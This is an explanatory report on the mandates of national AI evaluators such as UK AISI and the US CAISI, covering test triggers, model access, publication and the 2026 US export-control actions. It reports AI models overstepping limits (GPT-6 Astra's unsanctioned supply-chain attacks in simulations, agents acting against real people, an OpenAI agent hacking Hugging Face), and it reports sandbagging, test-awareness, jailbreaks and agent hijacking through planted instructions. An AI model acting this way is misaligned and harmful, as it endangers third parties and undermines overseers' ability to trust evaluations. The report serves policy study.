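# The mandate of a national AI evaluator: when it must test, which models it covers and what it may do with its findings

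## What a public AI evaluator does and what its mandate must settle

A public AI evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models, or has others test them on its behalf, to find out what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Britain has had one since November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with developers. The European Commission's AI Office has powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models. An evaluator's mandate is the text that sets out what it must, may and may not do. It can be a statute, an executive order, a contract or just a policy paper.

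No mandate can get more out of a test than the test is able to show.

### What the tests show

The British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), defined evaluations as "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties". It also said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and that the institute would not declare any system safe.

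Public attention goes mostly to tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Evaluators never observe this directly, so they infer it from the model's performance on a particular day with particular tools.

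The methods vary in cost and realism. Question sets are among the simplest. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, describes biology and chemistry sets with more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which human specialists score only 38% and 48% respectively. Agent tasks give the model tools and a simulated environment. Uplift studies measure how much models help people. Non-experts who used frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

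Zero Energy, a recent agent task, shows what a strong result looks like. UK AISI spent five months building it as a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The test shows that the model has the ability, but does not measure how much of it a customer could use.

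The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence than the successes of its successor, because the earlier model may have been unable to do the task or may only have needed better tools or more time. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of capabilities. A model might also hold back on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states this worry formally: a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can reproduce exactly the behaviour of a weaker model. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it has no more, unless the model cooperates. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when a prompt tells them to, but had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*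 (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A test that finds nothing is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and a mandate that treats it as clearance is risky.

Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get a harmful answer out of the finished product. Specialists try to "jailbreak" the model by wording or structuring requests so that its refusals fail. The AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert work as the other. Such a result measures the effort these particular attackers needed, and a cleverer attacker may need less.

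Sample size also limits what a test can show. If *n* independent attempts produce no harmful answers, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean attempts rule out a rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean attempts, and even then a service that handles a million such requests a day could produce up to 100 harmful answers daily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this bound to eight test suites and concludes that they are adequate for harm rates near 1 in 100 but not near 1 in 10,000.

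An evaluator cannot substitute a knowledge test for a refusal test, or the reverse. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such evaluations, points out that a model may contain hazardous information but refuse to provide it, so a knowledge score overstates the risk. A refusal rate can understate the risk, since a model that refuses nearly every request may still be very useful to a criminal when it does answer.

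Evaluators have lately added tests of what a model tends to do without being told to. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it simulated cyber exercises and watched whether it went beyond their scope. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it did so at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had reason to use simulations, because in August 2026 it had reported that agents with internet access in one of its own evaluations took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most evaluation only around the start of October. Anyone drafting a mandate with a fixed testing deadline should consider that the evaluator may have to pause its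 tests.

### Compute, weights and access

Laws need a criterion that can be applied before anyone has tested a model, and lawmakers have often chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26. Compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computing when the model is used. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model cheaply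 on the outputs of a large one.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can fix it, restrict it or switch it off. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can remove the safeguards. This now applies to capable models as well as weak ones. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them.

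Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not it ever releases the model publicly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that could block internal deployment.

Then there is the access level, meaning how far into a model the evaluator can reach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates three levels:

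- With black-box access the evaluator sends in questions and reads the answers, as a customer would, though possibly before release.
- With grey-box access the evaluator also gets some of the internals, or may retrain the model on its own data, for example to remove the habit of refusing and see what knowledge lies underneath.
- With white-box access the evaluator can study everything inside, including the weights and the activity they produce while the model works on an answer.

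*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers things around the model such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. A customer's level of access is a poor basis for testing because guardrails hide the model's full capability and query limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics. The Zero Energy result depended on OpenAI supplying a version with the safeguards off. Where no law requires this kind of access, it depends on the developer's willingness to provide it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI might not get the two companies' next models.

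### The first institutes

The UK government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million. In November, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government argued that companies ran most tests internally and nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The institute depended on pledges from the leading companies for access to models.

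The same week, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It was to focus on standards and test environments, and also evaluate the most advanced models. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore followed, and an entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the British body as the model for all of them.

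The pioneering British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 24 February Britain's technology secretary, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, renamed the institute and said that its work does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Kyle named weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as its concerns, and presented these as the team's longstanding priorities. That slightly overstates the continuity, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things the institute would test for. In June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the American institute into CAISI. It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. A minister and a cabinet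 secretary made these changes by announcement, which is easy when a body's remit rests on executive decisions.

### What a mandate has to settle

However a government sets up its evaluator, somebody has to answer the same few questions, and leaving one blank is also an answer.

1. What triggers a test? It may be a date in the model's development, a quantity of compute, a worrying result or an accident. With no trigger in the text, the evaluator tests when a developer offers a model.
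2. Which models are covered? A definition may turn on compute, on measured ability, on the size of the company or on an official's decision.
3. What access does the developer owe, at which level, and for how long?
4. Who sees the findings? The evaluator may report to the developer, to ministers, to allied governments or to everyone. UK AISI for its first two years shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.
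5. What follows from a bad finding? Possibly nothing, possibly a duty to fix the problem, possibly a blocking order, which is a binding instruction not to release a model or to withdraw or restrict it.

The answers depend on one another. A strict rule about when to test is of little use if the evaluator has only the access a customer gets, and a power to block a release is hard to use well if testing happens a day before launch.

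The mandate must settle whether the evaluator is required to test or only allowed to. If it has a duty to test, it must do so whenever the trigger occurs, and a developer or a citizen can hold it to that. If it only has a power to test, it can choose its cases, which saves effort but lets a busy or timid agency test nothing. The mandate must also settle what developers are required to do. If a statute requires an agency to test every frontier model but doesn't require companies to hand over their models, the agency can fail in its duty through no fault of its own. A company can also have a duty to run tests and report them while the government tests nothing.

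The other distinction is whether the body evaluates, regulates or licenses, and car safety has examples of all three. Euro NCAP, which several European governments back, is an evaluator. It crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, but it cannot keep a poorly rated car off the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and a federal agency acts as a regulator. It enforces rules on cars that did not need its permission to go on sale, and it can test them and order a recall. The European Union uses licensing, so a new type of car cannot go on sale until an approval authority has passed it.

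A licensing authority must approve a product before it goes on sale, whereas a regulator can let it be sold without acting. One body can hold several of these roles, and an evaluator can pass its findings to a separate regulator. The British founding paper described its institute as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions.

### One model, from plan to release

Take an invented company, Marlow, and its invented model, Tern.

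In January Marlow plans its main training run, which will use 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens and 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A mandate could already require notice to the government, though there is nothing to test yet. The run ends in May, and Marlow has a base model with broad knowledge and no training in refusing requests. An evaluator could now measure the model's capabilities with very little interference, but it would learn nothing about the safeguards of the eventual product.

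Over the summer Marlow refines Tern with further training, which adds 8 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26. Under a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Tern becomes a covered model during this stage if all training counts, but never does if only the main run counts.

In August Marlow's engineers start using Tern for their own research. A mandate that applies only when a company offers a model to outsiders does not cover this use, however capable Tern is, and outsiders may not know that Tern exists. Then, in a company test, Tern breaks into a well-defended simulated network. A mandate could require the evaluator to test a model after such a result, provided that Marlow has to report it.

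Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before outside users get it, usually takes place in October, and the time available may be short. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, when a median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and published on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Four days is enough for automated runs but hardly enough for a laboratory study with human volunteers. If Marlow needs a licence, it must now wait for the decision before releasing Tern. If it does not, it starts selling Tern through its own servers, and a regulator can still order it to restrict or withdraw Tern after that.

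In December Marlow gives Tern new tools and another round of training. Whether Tern then needs a new test depends on how the mandate defines a new model. The following spring Marlow decides to publish the weights. The evaluator's last chance to act effectively is just before the upload, because a blocking order issued the day after would bind Marlow but wouldn't affect copies other people had already downloaded.

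## The United States: testing by agreement at CAISI

CAISI, the American evaluator, tests American companies' models because the companies have agreed to it. Its mandate consists of the tasks the commerce secretary sets and its agreements with individual developers, which give it models to test.

The center's name has changed again. An executive order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks, news agencies were calling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest agreements with developers predate the change and use the older name.

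### Two memoranda and a new mission

On 29 August 2024 CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these two as not legally binding. If OpenAI had withheld a model, the institute could have complained but probably could not have sued.

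President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the institute's creation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, CIO Dive quoted him as objecting to "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The objection was odd because the institute could not regulate anyone and wrote only voluntary guidelines.

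The centre has kept its new task list under another name. The opening items that SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported in June 2025 reappear almost word for word in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with adversaries' systems, which it checks for backdoors and foreign influence.

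The last item on the list requires the centre to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". So the same small office measures the dangers of American models and argues against foreign rules for them. An alarming result on an American model would give foreign regulators useful evidence for the rules the office is supposed to oppose.

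### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so the 2024 announcement is no longer a reliable guide to their terms. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement names Meta.

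The government has described the agreements in press releases, but *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that it did not disclose their details. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official account. Together with the 2024 announcement, it answers the basic questions about a mandate only in part:

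| Question | What NIST has announced | What the announcements leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a test? | Testing can take place before and after release | Any date, capability or amount of training compute that obliges either side to act |
| Which models? | In 2024, "major new models" | Who decides that a model is major |
| What access? | Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether they must, whether CAISI can examine the weights, and how long it gets |
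| Who sees the findings? | Developers and government experts share information | Who can approve publication |
| What follows? | "Voluntary product improvements" | What happens if the developer declines to make any |

As far as outsiders can tell, then, a test begins when a developer has a model to offer and CAISI wants to examine it. NIST says developers "frequently" supply such versions, which describes a habit rather than an obligation.

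Much of the expertise these tests need is in other parts of the government. NIST scientists can write a good chemistry test, but they may not know which missing detail stops an amateur from making a nerve agent, and officials who do know often cannot discuss it outside a classified setting. To bring in that expertise, the institute set up TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST describes TRAINS as a group of experts from several agencies, convened by CAISI, through which evaluators across the government regularly give feedback. These evaluators may also take part in the tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, TRAINS evaluates the models itself, but NIST's description is more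 reliable because NIST runs the arrangement.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's total also includes evaluations done after release, and NIST did not break it down by company or say how many evaluations led a developer to change anything. The total shows that developers do hand over models, but not much about what the testing achieves.

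The public has seen only a small part of this work. Since the 2025 renaming, the evaluations of named models on NIST's list of publications have all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. In one test, the evaluators sent plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. In another, the evaluators tried to hijack AI agents by planting hostile instructions in material that an agent would read while doing a job for its user. Agents running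 on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than those running on the American models.

The 94% figure is more striking than the hijacking result but probably less important. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a criminal can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. The hijacking result matters more to an ordinary business because an attacker could turn the software against users who mean no harm.

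In a later case, the testers had little time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, still describes the weights as forthcoming, so the testers apparently reported before anyone could download them. According to UK AISI's summary, the result shows that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models. Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights if the result had been alarming.

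These reports use American models as a baseline for the Chinese ones, but CAISI used to publish evaluations of American models in their own right. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Part of the difference comes from access. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without asking anybody, but it can test a closed American model before release only if the developer provides it, and the developer may attach conditions. Access cannot be the whole explanation, because the two companies accepted publication in 2024 and the British institute still publishes results on American models. These include OpenAI's latest, GPT-6.2 Astra, for which CAISI has published no assessment.

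The other part seems to be a decision in Washington. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from June that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. If the report is right, the instruction either did not cover Chinese models or did not last, because CAISI later published assessments of Kimi K3 and two Z.ai models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Later that month the centre issued a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

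CAISI decides how it tests models but apparently not whether its findings are published. If it discovers something worrying about an American model, the public may learn of it only if the administration permits publication, and perhaps only if the developer does too. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can do for a bioweapons programme would help people who want one. But that would be a reason to cut passages from a report, and it would apply equally to Chinese and American models.

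### The case for keeping it voluntary

The best argument for the arrangement is that it produced tests when no law did. NIST stresses that it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. A statute that specified the tests in 2024 would have specified tests for chatbots, shortly before agents that break into networks became the pressing concern.

Testing by agreement can also give the evaluator better access. A company that expects a fine or a ban after a bad result has good reason to hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer the questions. A company that faces no penalty risks little by supplying a version of the model with the safeguards off and explaining how to get the most out of it. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes a similar argument: the science of evaluation depends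 on sustained collaboration between industry, government and research institutions, and cannot advance through isolated research or one-off tests. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about access is sound, as the Zero Energy test showed.

CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a developer that would rather not cooperate can decline it. It therefore works best on the companies that need the least oversight.

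### What happens when interests diverge

Suppose that Marlow, the invented company with the model Tern, signs an agreement like those of May 2026. When Tern breaks into the simulated network in Marlow's own test, the announced terms do not oblige Marlow to tell CAISI or to stop its engineers from using Tern for their own research. In October Marlow supplies a version without safeguards. CAISI and its colleagues from other agencies find that this version could help someone attack a power grid, and they tell Marlow. Most companies in Marlow's position would probably strengthen the safeguards, but if Marlow launches Tern unchanged, CAISI cannot issue an order blocking the launch.

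The government has some leverage as a customer. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI helps evaluate AI during federal procurement, for a government platform called USAi. Marlow could lose a sale to federal agencies because of a poor result, but the result wouldn't keep Tern off the market.

Marlow could also stop supplying models if it expected trouble. It would lose some goodwill in Washington, which matters mainly to companies that want government contracts. This is plausible, as there were reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold their next models even from the British institute, which has far more money than CAISI. A rival that never signed an agreement would face no test before release. After release, CAISI could test the rival's model only as an ordinary customer, unless the company published the weights.

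The government's commitment to the agreements is no firmer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed CAISI's mission with an announcement in 2025, and CAISI then renegotiated its existing agreements to match. It has since become unclear who directs the centre. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, around April to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official justified the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

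PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was never independent in any strong sense, since a secretary can change its name and tasks by announcement, though the article called it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. An official who reports to the people in charge of promoting American AI may find it harder to tell them that an American model is dangerous. The centre also had no permanent leader by then, according to ABC News, although it had announced the May agreements under a newly appointed director, Chris Fall.

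Money is another limit. For 2024 Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute, less than a tenth of what its British counterpart had started with. The Associated Press still called the centre "tiny" in November 2026. A small staff is a tighter constraint than a small computing budget for work like the Zero Energy network, which British testers spent months building but could run a model against cheaply.

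CAISI works with outside organisations to do more than its staff could alone. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under a research agreement with the centre. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use, and the researchers found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

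DualChem is useful to a government because its questions are not public, so developers cannot easily train their models to pass. This secrecy also means that the evaluator relies on Scale, a supplier with its own interests. Scale builds tests for private companies as well as public bodies, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

### Attempts to put the centre into law

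Congress has considered giving the centre a basis in law. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of 2024, would have established the institute by statute, with much the same work it was already doing, including tests and voluntary standards. That autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations urged Congress to make the institute permanent. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill, but it lapsed at the end of the session without a final vote.

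A law of that sort, confirming only the centre's present tasks, would protect it from a secretary who wanted to abolish it and make it easier to fund each year. It would not give the centre a right to any company's model, so its access to models would remain as uncertain as before. The FRONTIER Act, a more recent proposal, relies instead on licensed private verifiers.

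## The United States: the June 2026 executive order and its classified threshold

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, added a second route to government testing beside CAISI's agreements and put other agencies in charge of it. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but its third section lets developers give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. Officials identify those models using a classified test and threshold.

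### What the order provides

Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, with the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the lead. The first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA and White House advisers. The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers.

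A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help from such tools.

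In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Press reports usually describe them only as a period before release. If Marlow, the invented company, wanted its partners to have Tern on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public would get Tern after the partner stage, and the order doesn't limit how long that stage can last. An earlier draft, which Gizmodo obtained after President Trump called off the signing in May, would have allowed the government access up to 90 days before wider release.

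The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a pathogen falls below it, although CAISI's own task list includes biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has no role of its own in the section, and its parent, NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult. The order also does not specify how much access the government gets or what happens if the testers find something alarming.

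Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause governs only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that existing law gives a department. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that the government kept off the market could not win a case by relying on the clause.

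In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalty in the order for companies that stay out of the framework. They warn, however, that it may be harder for these companies to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers, which section 5 had preserved. Anthropic had released two versions of its latest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June suspending access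 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including American users.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government could check it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), administration officials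 gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

In the letter itself, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. This risk calls for a different remedy from a jailbreak, because a better filter can stop the jailbreak, but a foreign intelligence service could still use the model for everything the filter lets through.

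Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter rested on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over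 emerging technologies before.

Neither provision fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, yet the letter excluded Canadians and Russians alike. More fundamentally, someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer never receives the model. Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside those rules and has said that potential access is not a release.

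The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distil Fable from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country covers source code but excludes compiled code, even though a patient engineer can work back from compiled code to the source. If that possibility does not make sharing compiled code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable one. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export-control list and given the department a stronger legal case, but the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025.

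Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process and whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court in Washington.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It had also promised government evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models and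 their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a standard that no other developer could apply to its own model.

Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, the approval lasted three days. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, so the department's own testers apparently thought well of safeguards that their secretary had found inadequate.

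Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security notes speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out. Without published criteria, outsiders can neither confirm nor rule this out.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request".

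OpenAI presented this arrangement as voluntary, and it received no directive like the one to Anthropic. The arrangement was still stricter than anything in the June order, which has developers and the government choose partners together. In a memo reported by The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

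CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the general release was scheduled for the next day, after a delay of about two weeks. OpenAI had said that a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release models. But it probably found the request hard to refuse, because its main rival's best product was still off the market by government order at the time.

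### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. The order makes the benchmark classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The framework, which sets rules for how companies and officials deal with each other, is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would still not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

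Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that on 4 August officials showed the finished text to representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the invited companies were working largely from memory. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

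The contents are known only from people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the text defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September said the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Under the order, by contrast, a model's score on a cyber test determines whether it is covered. The reported definition could cover a model that is dangerous in biology, which the order's threshold would miss, but it excludes open-weight models, which the order does not exempt.

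During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees can use it and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release. Such versions are suitable for testing safeguards, but leave little time to fix a deeper fault. Several officials would share the review, with no single office in charge, so a company with a dispute may not know who can resolve it. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Axios' sources raised this gap after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

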